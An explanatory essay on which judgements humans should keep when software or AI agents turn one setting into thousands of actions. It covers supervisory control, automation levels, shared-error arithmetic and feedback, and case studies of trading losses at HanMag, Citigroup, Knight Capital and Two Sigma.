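# Which decisions humans should keep when AI carries out thousands of actions derived from them

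## How does one human decision become thousands of automated actions?

In much automated work, a person makes a judgement once and software applies it many times. A trader enters an estimate of risk, and a program uses it to quote prices all day. An advertiser decides how much to pay for a new customer, and a program bids for advertising space on that basis. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked how to divide authority between the two. The question arises again with AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal someone gave them. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that people who hand long tasks to agents often specify the result they want much more clearly than who may decide what along the way.

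A *setting* is a judgement that a person fixes in advance and software then applies to many actions. It may be a target, a number used in a calculation, a rule or a written instruction. Each order, bid or command that the software produces from a setting is a *derived action*, and *propagation* is the automatic process that turns one setting into many derived actions. The *target* is the setting that specifies the result the software should reach, and the *measurement* is the data the software uses to check its progress towards that result. A *limit* is a bound that derived actions may not cross, whatever the target. A *hard limit* is one that the person or program doing the work cannot override, while a *soft limit* is only a warning that the person can dismiss.

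### A trader, an advertiser and a developer

An option is a right to buy or sell something, often shares, at a fixed price by a fixed date. Options market makers offer both to buy and to sell options, and earn the difference between the two prices. An option's value depends heavily on volatility, meaning how much the share price will move before that date, which traders have to estimate. According to Tse's *A market-making model for an options portfolio*, they start from the volatility that current option prices imply and then form their own view, often from company news and the state of the economy. Software turns that view into prices. *Algorithmic market making for options* (2019) gives an example with 20 options on a single €10 share, where every quote depends on the same short list of parameters, including a starting volatility of 15% a year. Clients request a price for each option 12.5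 to 30 times a day, so that one list produces between 250 and 600 quotes daily.

The trader also decides how much margin, or "edge", to demand over the calculated value. Exegy's *Auto RFQ Documentation* (2021), the manual for a program that answers requests for quotes, describes one edge setting for buying and another for selling. *Options market maker protections*, from the trading firm Optiver, recommends only two kinds of limits: caps on traded volume and caps on the "Greeks", the standard measures of how much a position gains or loses when prices or volatility move.

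An advertiser on Google can hand over bidding in much the same way. Google holds an auction when an ad could appear. Under the scheme described in Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, the advertiser sets a target CPA, the average price to pay per conversion (a sale, a sign-up or some other customer action), and the software works out a bid for each auction from signals such as device, location and time of day. With a target of $10, some conversions will cost more and some less. Adjustments for particular devices change the target rather than the individual bids, so adding 40% for mobile raises the $10 target to $14 there.

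A software developer who uses Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, might type one sentence asking it to repair a failing test. From that sentence, the agent can read files, edit them, run commands and rerun the test. The developer can also write rules that block certain commands, and the program around the AI model enforces those rules regardless of the developer's instruction. An employer can forbid the modes that skip the developer's approval, using a settings file that the developer cannot override.

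| | Options trader | Advertiser | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The edge on each trade | $10 per conversion, on average | "Repair the failing test" |
| Measurement | Option values calculated from the trader's volatility estimate | The conversions the advertiser chose to count | Test results |
| Limits | Traded volume, Greeks | Budget, sometimes a maximum bid | Rules that block commands |
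| Derived actions | Quotes | Bids | Commands and file edits |

In the trader's column, the measurement requires the hardest human judgement. If the volatility estimate is too low, the software will sell options too cheaply and still record an edge on every sale. This is a *shared error*, which affects every derived action because it is in a setting they all use. An *independent error* affects only one derived action, as when an agent mistypes a file name.

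People used to handle orders between the judgement and the trade, and they caught some errors of both kinds. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how American exchanges worked until about a decade earlier. Orders came in by telephone, and clerks wrote them down and passed them on. At each step, someone who knew where the market was trading could ask whether the order contained a slip.

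### Supervisory control

Human-factors researchers call the position of these three people *supervisory control*. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) briefly defines it as people allocating tasks to one or more machines and then monitoring them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an early statement of the idea, reviewed how a person on the surface could run vehicles and robot arms far below, and how much of the work a computer could take over. An experimental arm at MIT in those years let its operator record once how to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, then repeat the routine by pressing one button.

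Sheridan, in *Automation*, splits the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. The supervisor chooses the settings during planning and programming. The other four functions depend on the supervisor watching the work and understanding it well enough to step in, an assumption that has held up poorly since.

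### Levels and functions of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contained a ten-level scale of automation, which Mirsky and colleagues still cite as the canonical example of its kind. In the best-known, shortened version, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only when asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

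The advertiser's software operates at quite different levels of automation for the bids and for the target on which they all depend. The bids are at around level 7 or 8, since the software places them and the advertiser reads the results afterwards. The target is closer to level 4. If the campaign has a history, Google recommends a figure based on the average cost over the last 30 days, and the advertiser can accept it or type in another.

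Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems. Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly solves the problem by applying the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The trader's quoting software gathers market prices by itself. The trader and the software share the analysis, since the trader supplies the volatility estimate and the software does the arithmetic. The software then chooses and sends each quote automatically.

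Johnson and colleagues think this does not go far enough, because it still ignores how the functions depend on one another. They ask whether the person or the machine holds the power when the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. They also note that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough. For instance, we can call Google's software fully autonomous at bidding without knowing who chose the $10. Neither the ten levels nor the four functions measure how many later actions depend on a decision, which is the first thing one would want to know about a setting.

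Different parties can also own different settings, as the trading case shows best. Up to four may own settings that affect the same quote. The trader owns the volatility estimate and may also set risk limits, but only below those set by the firm's risk manager. The clearing broker, a firm that answers financially for its customers' trades, can impose its own limits, and so can the exchange. A description of how autonomous the desk is would leave out all these owners. Divided ownership matters because each owner may rely on another. Chicago Fed researchers who interviewed more than 30 vendors, brokers, traders and exchange staff found that some clearing brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks to stop erroneous orders, and that at times nobody in the chain could see a trading firm's whole exposure. A better description of the desk would name the person who can change each setting.

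### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what work remains for people once a machine runs an industrial process, and included some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. In practice, they watch the machine and take over when it fails.

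Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, yet has to step in when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get that feel, but someone who must act at once cannot. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

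People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does little to help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, an automatic controller may hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond correction. Similarly, if rivals drove up auction prices, the advertiser's software might hold the average near $10 by winning fewer auctions, and anyone who watched only the average would see nothing wrong.

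The part of Bainbridge's argument most relevant to settings is about checking. When people can specify a decision fully, a computer makes it faster than they can and considers more factors, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. A person can only judge at what Bainbridge calls a "meta-level" whether the results look acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what grounds the person would have for rejecting its answer. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way an impossible task.

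Endsley and Kaber later tested part of this with 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. The participants did a simulated control task with different parts automated, and sometimes the automation failed. Automating execution helped most while everything worked, but people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been handling execution for them. A simulation with 30 people is weak evidence about an options desk, though execution is the part that a trader, an advertiser or a developer gives up by working through settings.

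Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that seemed impractical. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

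### Deciding, approving and stopping

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe how autopilots turned pilots from direct operators into "parameter adjusters". They also distinguish the power to define goals from final authority over crucial choices. Much confusion about human control comes from treating such powers as one.

Deciding a setting fixes something that every later action will use, whereas approving an action only lets that action run. People usually approve actions through an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs, which corresponds to level 5 of the old scale. In Claude Code, the prompt shows a command, such as the one that runs the project's tests, and asks whether to proceed. A plain yes applies only to that command. But the prompt also offers "Yes, and don't ask again", which for a command like this normally saves a rule for every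 future session in the same code repository. A developer who picks it has decided a setting, probably with no more thought than a single approval gets. Another answer switches to a mode in which a software classifier reviews the actions in the developer's place.

Approving an action is also different from limiting what it can affect. Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before it acts, from the sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach once it runs. If a developer approves a harmful command by mistake, the sandbox will still prevent some of the damage.

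Either a person or software can stop the flow of derived actions. For example, a trader may configure Exegy's program to withdraw its quotes and halt when the market breaches a parameter the trader has set. Designers can easily overlook the stop. Johnson and colleagues noticed that at level 6 of the famous scale, the machine is supposed to inform the person in time to be stopped, but the accompanying list of functions doesn't include stopping. Stopping also corrects nothing by itself. If the trader pulls every quote because the volatility estimate was wrong, the trades already made still stand, and the software will price from the same estimate when it restarts unless someone changes it.

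## Why does a wrong setting do more damage than wrong actions?

If an options trader's volatility estimate is wrong, every quote repeats the mistake until someone changes the estimate. A clerk who mistypes an order gets only that order wrong, and the next clerk's mistake may well be in the opposite direction. Over thousands of trades, the clerks' mistakes largely cancel while the trader's add up, so the trader's total error is much larger.

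### Adding up 10,000 errors

Suppose software makes N purchases using one estimate of what an item is worth. Purchase i costs too much or too little by S + Eᵢ, where S is the shared error in the estimate and Eᵢ is the independent error in that purchase. Both errors average zero. The total error is N × S plus the sum of the N independent errors.

The standard deviation measures how far a random quantity typically lands from its average, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. Variances are easier to work with, because those of independent quantities simply add. If each independent error has standard deviation e, then N of them together have variance Ne². The shared error is a single quantity multiplied by N, which multiplies its variance by N². So if S has standard deviation s, the variance of the total error is

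N²s² + Ne²

and the square root of this is the total's standard deviation, or "spread".

Over N = 10,000 actions, independent errors of $1 each give the total a spread of √10,000 × $1 = $100. A $1 error shared by every action adds up to 10,000 × $1 = $10,000, so a shared error of one cent is enough to reach $100.

Correcting the estimate can therefore reduce the total spread far more than correcting individual purchases. If the error in the estimate and the independent error in each purchase are both $1, the total spread is $10,000.50. Fixing every independent error in all 10,000 purchases would reduce it by only 50 cents, to $10,000. Halving the error in the estimate instead would reduce it to about $5,001.

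The same calculation applies in electrical calibration. The JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international standards bodies, gives the example of a laboratory that calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects the ten in series. Treating their errors as independent gives a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction.

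The JCGM recommends listing a shared instrument as a separate input, rather than as a small uncertainty in each measurement made with it. The next step is to work out how much the final result changes when each input changes slightly. If 10,000 equal purchases depend on one estimate, a small change in that estimate affects the result 10,000 times as much as the same change in the price of one purchase.

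### Errors that are only partly shared

Most real actions have some influences in common and others of their own. Let each action's error have standard deviation e, and let r be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Squaring the total error produces N terms for single errors, which average e² each, and N(N − 1) terms for pairs of errors, which average re² each. The variance of the total is then

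Ne²[1 + (N − 1)r]

For N = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the bracket is 100.99, so the spread rises by its square root, about tenfold, from $100 to $1,005. Even r = 0.0001 roughly doubles the variance. A shared error of 10 cents within a total error of $1 per action produces a correlation of 0.01, and nobody would spot it by comparing a few actions.

Dividing N by the same bracket gives the effective number of independent actions, N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. Here that number is 99, and it can't exceed 1/r, or 100, however many actions the software adds. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply this formula to teams of AI agents that answer the same question. On 724 hard multiple-choice questions, thirty agents that read and discussed one another's answers produced no more variety than a single agent. They had agreed almost completely before the discussion began.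 On mathematical word problems, thirty agents that didn't see one another's answers produced as much variety as about six independent agents, and discussion cut that to 1.8. Most of the models were small open ones. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), varying the prompts cannot remove an error that agents share because they run on the same underlying model.

Using models from different companies might help, but the evidence is mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that combining model families was the only change they tried that raised the ceiling. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, are less hopeful. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was correlated across models, so averaging over any number of them would remove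 only about half the variance. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similar models were. Both results could hold, since Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams consisted of small models. The evidence from Ross, So and colleagues is also limited, because seven models make only 21 pairs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. At a correlation of 0.78, three models are equivalent to fewer than 1.2 independent ones. Some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training, which makes the figure less reliable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that models may agree because they all pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones. That matters for explaining the correlation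 but not for adding up losses, because the losses are just as large whatever made the models fail together. I worry more about the comparison itself.

All these figures come from models that faced the same question. Agents serving 10,000 different customers may have much less in common, though the formula requires very little.

### What feedback corrects

So far the software has acted without checking its results. The advertiser's bidding software, however, compares the measured cost per conversion with the target and adjusts its bids. Engineers call this feedback, and it protects against some errors far better than others.

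Let x be the target and y the output. H is the measurement, so the software receives Hy as its reading of the output, and H = 1 means an accurate reading. The software acts on the gap between target and reading, x − Hy. G is the strength of the machinery, or how much output it produces per unit of gap. Then y = G(x − Hy), and collecting the terms in y gives

y = Gx/(1 + GH)

With G = 100, H = 1 and a target of 1, the output is 100/101, or about 0.990.

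| Change | True output | Effect on output | Output as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.990 | | 0.990 |
| G falls by 20% | 0.988 | −0.25% | 0.988 |
| H rises by 20% | 0.826 | −16.5% | 0.992 |
| x rises by 20% | 1.188 | +20% | 1.188 |

When GH is large, the 1 in the denominator of y = Gx/(1 + GH) hardly matters, and y is close to x/H. The result then depends on the target x and the measurement H, but hardly at all on G, the strength of the machinery. Feedback therefore corrects faulty execution but passes on errors in the target or the measurement almost in full.

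The last column is the worrying one because the true output falls by a sixth when the measurement reads 20% too high, while the measured output moves slightly closer to the target. An advertiser whose tracking counts some sales twice has this problem, and a report based on that tracking will look fine.

Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, applied the principle to long-distance telephone lines, where signals passed through many amplifiers in a row and the effects of small variations in battery voltage added up. Black built amplifiers with far more gain than the line needed, then fed the output back to remove the excess. Raising the supply from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a conventional amplifier of similar size. Feedback did not protect against variations in the feedback circuit, because Black showed that with strong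 feedback the amplification depends on that circuit and no longer on the amplifier.

Boyd's lecture *Feedback control systems* gives a more everyday example, a heater meant to keep a plate at 150°F. If the room is 5° colder than the designer assumed, the plate ends up 5° too cold without a thermometer and 0.45° too cold with one. But by the same equations, a thermometer that reads 5° too high makes the plate about 4.5° too cold, an error that a heater with no thermometer would have avoided.

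Feedback can also hide deterioration in the machinery it corrects, as Bainbridge warned. In the formula, G can fall by 90% before the output drops by 10%.

### Loss before a stop

If nothing corrects an error automatically, the damage depends on how long it runs:

loss before a stop = actions per second × loss per action × seconds until halted

Software that sends 50 orders a second and loses $2 on each will lose $60,000 in ten minutes. The insurer Chubb warns its customers about the same combination in AI, where errors replicate across transactions and incidents unfold faster than the response. A trading desk can have very little time to respond, as was the case at HanMag, a South Korean brokerage ruined by a wrong input in 2013.

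The seconds until halted include the time it takes someone to notice the error, which is longer for smaller errors. Suppose each action also has an independent error of $1, so the spread of the total after N actions is √N dollars, and that a shared loss stands out once it reaches twice that spread. A shared loss of one cent per action stands out after 40,000 actions, when 0.01N = 2√N. The table compares three sizes of loss at 50 actions a second, allowing one more minute to halt the software after someone notices.

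| Shared loss per action | Actions before it stands out | Loss by then | Loss in the next minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cent | 40,000 | $400 | $30 |
| 10 cents | 400 | $40 | $300 |
| $1 | 4 | $4 | $3,000 |

Most of the money lost to a large error is lost after someone notices it and before they stop it, so stopping faster saves nearly all of the money. A small error does most of its damage before anyone could tell it from bad luck, so stopping faster would hardly help, and only a better check of the setting would. The table's figures also depend on someone measuring the true loss, which the options trader's software does not do.

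### The case for central settings

Whether 10,000 separate judgements do less damage than one depends on whose losses we count. The spread describes the firm's net total, in which an overcharge to one customer cancels an undercharge to another. The firm may be content with that, but customers will object to being charged the wrong amount. With independent errors of $1, the average customer pays about 80 cents too much or too little. The wrong charges add up to about $8,000, while the firm's net error is only around $100. A single central price with an error of 10 cents would produce about $800 in wrong charges, but the firm's spread would rise to $1,000.

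Separate judgements can also treat similar cases differently for no good reason. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research on prediction models that are equally accurate overall but give conflicting predictions about the same person. Under a central setting, an applicant's result no longer depends on which model or clerk handles the file.

Separate judgements aren't fully independent either, since people in one firm read the same news and had the same training. If their errors were independent, a central judgement over 10,000 cases would have to be 100 times as accurate as each separate one to match the spread of their total error. With a correlation of 0.01 it would need to be only ten times as accurate, and with 0.1 about three times. Ten thousand one-minute decisions take about four working weeks, and a firm could spend that time on a single estimate instead. That might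 not make the estimate ten times as accurate, and for something like future volatility it probably wouldn't.

Central settings are also much easier to repair. One correction fixes every later action, and if the error was the same 10 cents for everyone, the firm can refund 10 cents to everyone. Independent errors would need 10,000 investigations. (Some actions, such as completed trades, may be impossible to reverse either way.)

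Ross and colleagues found that sharing can both reduce and increase error in a simulated market for one asset. As they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents, the price followed the true value more closely. Then they gave every agent the same comments each round, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. In an all-agent market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42–68% did when they were false, depending on the model. Because the comments told the agents which estimate to use, the experiment resembles a wrong setting more than a rumour. It had only three runs per condition, but the effect was in the direction the variance formula predicts.

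A shared rule can do harm even when it is accurate, at least when separate organisations share it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a different model of a hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both papers model employers competing for the same people, so they provide little evidence on a single firm's choice between one setting and many.

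### Where the arithmetic fails

The variance formula assumes that losses add, so that 10,000 losses of $1 are as bad as one of $10,000, but this is often untrue. Near the best possible target, profit is almost flat, and halving an error in the target cuts the loss to about a quarter. In other cases, harm may begin only at a threshold. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

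*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) applies the formula to agents that compete for a limited resource, and argues that correlation raises the risk of overload. The paper sets capacity equal to average demand, so a wider spread makes overloads larger but not necessarily more frequent. When there is some spare capacity, a wider spread also makes overloads far more frequent. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 50% chance of using a system with room for 5,200. If they decide independently, demand averages 5,000 with a spread of 50, and the chance of an overload is about 1 in 30,000. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the spread is about 500, and the agents overload the system about a third of the time, assuming demand follows a bell curve.

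The formula also leaves out how actions affect one another. In a chain of agent steps, an error that starts out independent can become an input to every later step. The feedback equation for y has a similar limitation, because it describes a system that has settled down. With delays in the loop, strong feedback can make the output swing back and forth indefinitely, which Black and other telephone engineers called "singing".

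A shared error can affect different actions in opposite directions. If a trading desk has bought as many similar options as it has sold, a wrong volatility estimate will misstate the value of both by similar amounts, and the errors will roughly cancel. Errors are less likely to cancel in new trades, because clients choose which quotes to accept. When the estimate is too low, the desk offers options too cheaply and clients buy them, while its own bids are too low to attract sellers. The desk then trades mostly on the side where it loses money, and probably more often than usual.

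## What do losses on automated trading desks show?

Regulators and courts have investigated a few trading losses in enough detail to trace the orders behind each one to a single setting. The four cases below lasted from two minutes to almost two years, and none began with a trader misjudging the market.

### HanMag Securities, December 2013

HanMag was a small South Korean brokerage that traded options on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies. It used a program licensed from a software vendor. Someone entered the interest rate and other inputs before the market opened, and the program then quoted prices by itself.

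The interest rate normally has little effect on an option's price. A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price. The holder pays that price only when using the option and can earn interest on the money until then. Pricing software therefore discounts the fixed price, for example by dividing it by 1 + r × days/365, where r is the yearly interest rate and "days" is the number of days left. For a call option with a fixed price of 225 points and ten days left, a 3% rate adds about 0.18 points to the option's price. Doubling the rate would add only another 0.18, on an option that might cost more than 30.

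On 12 December 2013, someone typed "remaining days/0" instead of "remaining days/365". According to the Supreme Court of Korea's *2017다227264 부당이득금* (2023), a judgment in one of the lawsuits that followed, this person worked for the vendor, whose staff HanMag had allowed to enter the inputs. Press accounts often describe the person as a HanMag employee.

Dividing by zero gives no usable number. The program normally used its inputs to calculate the most it would pay for an option and the least it would accept, and traded within that range when recent prices indicated it could profit. According to HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, who was suing to recover the money, the bad input left the program without a range, and it kept quoting from other traders' latest prices alone. The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* reports,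 for example, that just after the market opened, one call option could be sold for 32.5 points or bought for 34.55, while HanMag's program offered to sell it at 0.51 or buy it at 62.65.

HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, roughly $40 million, in 143 seconds. It had only about 20 billion won of equity, according to *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (Song, 2014). HanMag counted 36,100 mistaken orders, according to the Financial Times' *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*, while a Korea Exchange executive put the number of trades at 39,000 in a talk covered by PostTrade 360 (2025). At 39,000 trades, HanMag made about 270 trades a second and lost an average of 1.2 million won on each. The losses varied a lot, since the courts found that many of the trades with HanMag's biggest counterparty were priced near the options' expected value.

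If HanMag lost money at an even pace, its equity was gone after about 62 seconds. The employee noticed the mistake and unplugged the computer after about two minutes, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Finger Slip Causes Hundreds of Trillions to Vanish*. That is quick for a person, but someone twice as fast would still have lost 23 billion won. Only an automatic stop could have saved the firm, and the exchange executive described HanMag as one of the few participants without one. Managers had also been urging traders to maximise profit at the expense of risk policy.

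The exchange's checks did not stop the orders either. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, asked the exchange in a 2014 letter, *Review of clearing house risk management procedures*, to set automatic limits on each member's total exposure, because manual checks come too late. From September 2014, the exchange could reject orders more than 1–5% away from the last trade, which should have caught both quotes above.

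Most counterparties returned their gains, but a Singapore fund, Cassia Capital, kept about 36 billion won, and HanMag could not cancel those trades in court. Korean law lets a party cancel a contract it made by mistake, unless it was grossly negligent. Even a grossly negligent party can cancel if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The courts found gross negligence, partly because HanMag had let the staff of an unlicensed vendor enter numbers that affected its quotes. They did not find that Cassia had exploited the mistake, since it had placed many of its orders before the market opened and had traded in the same way before and after that day. Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that when HanMag's bankruptcy ended, about 11 years after it began, creditors owed 43.5 billion won received 3.4 billion.

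HanMag's case shows a weakness in ranking settings by how much a slight change in each one affects the result. The interest rate would rank near the bottom by that test, far below volatility. It was dangerous because the program also needed it to calculate a limit, and an impossible value removed that limit.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup's London trading arm a total of £61.6 million over a trader's mistake and the controls that failed to catch it. On 2 May 2022, a client wanted to sell a large number of share-index futures, and the trade would leave the bank exposed to falling share prices. The trader decided to offset part of that exposure by selling $58 million of European shares.

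The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the exact error. A tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system directly. It had one field, "Notional", for the basket's value in dollars and another, "Quantity", for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity". Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

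The trader did check the size of the basket, but in a field that was broken that day. The field should have shown the quantity multiplied by the index's last closing price. The data feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and was selling, so the minus sign may not have looked odd. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

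The trader then saw a window with 711 warnings, 18 lines at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The basket as a whole had a soft limit of $100 million, but the warning for it was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

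The hard limits applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order was worth only about $1.3 billion, so the limits blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion and let through the other 291. A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped everything. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to Europe.

Luckily for Citigroup, the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. Other controls rejected seven more orders at the outset and suspended 242 after they had begun to trade. One control suspended trading in any share whose price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in the volatile markets of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

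The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking a separate risk screen to see whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen showed a position of minus $800 million, growing quickly, instead of about plus $1.1 billion. A positive position meant that the bank would gain if share prices rose. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after it had gone through. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached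 the algorithm, and lost $48 million.

The two regulators' figures differ slightly. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard alerts and the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, which would fit if seven orders broke both hard limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority also rounds the delay to 15 minutes. Their accounts of the second monitoring team's alerts are harder to reconcile. That team's system let through only eight, so the team missed most of the basket. The FCA calls these information alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority does so in one place, but elsewhere describes them as the remainder of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

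### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission issued its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight updated the router's code to handle a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the work. As a result, an order with this marker would run the new code on seven servers but switch on Power Peg on the eighth.

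Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server kept sending child orders for customer orders that had already been filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

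All 212 customer orders were correct, and so was the target of filling each one. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that measurement. In the feedback equation, y = Gx/(1 + GH), this means the feedback term, H, is zero. The output, y, is then Gx, so only the system's gain, G, limits the response to a given input, x.

Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

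The firm had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading and losing an average of around $10 million a minute. The team increased the damage by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. As Bainbridge had described, the staff had to diagnose a fault they had never seen in a system they normally left alone.

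### Two Sigma, 2021–2023

Two Sigma is an American investment firm that uses computer models to predict how securities will perform and to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that a former employee, Jian Wu, secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly made them largely copy the forecasts of the firm's other models, while claiming that they made their own. The changes allegedly led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, costing certain clients at least $165 million. The firm later repaid them.

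Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that the scheme inflated Wu's pay for one year to about $23 million and that, when the firm found out, Wu altered the parameters again to hide the earlier changes.

Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) quotes a 2023 court filing in which Wu blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. In separate findings against the firm in January 2025, the SEC supported part of this account. It found that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters and that Two Sigma took four years to address staff warnings about it. Whatever a court concludes about Wu's motives,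 the firm had not effectively decided who could change these parameters.

Checking individual trades would probably not have exposed the changes. A purchase based on a copied forecast looks like any other purchase, and the forecast may be good. The harm came from giving one forecast more weight than the firm intended, because several supposedly separate models were repeating it. The loss averaged less than $400,000 per trading day over the period. Knight lost that much in a little over two seconds.

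### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Setting that failed | How far it spread | Time | Loss | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HanMag | Days in an interest-rate formula | About 39,000 trades | 143 seconds | 46.2 billion won | The employee |
| Citigroup | Size of a basket of shares | 349 orders | About 14 minutes | $48 million | The trader |
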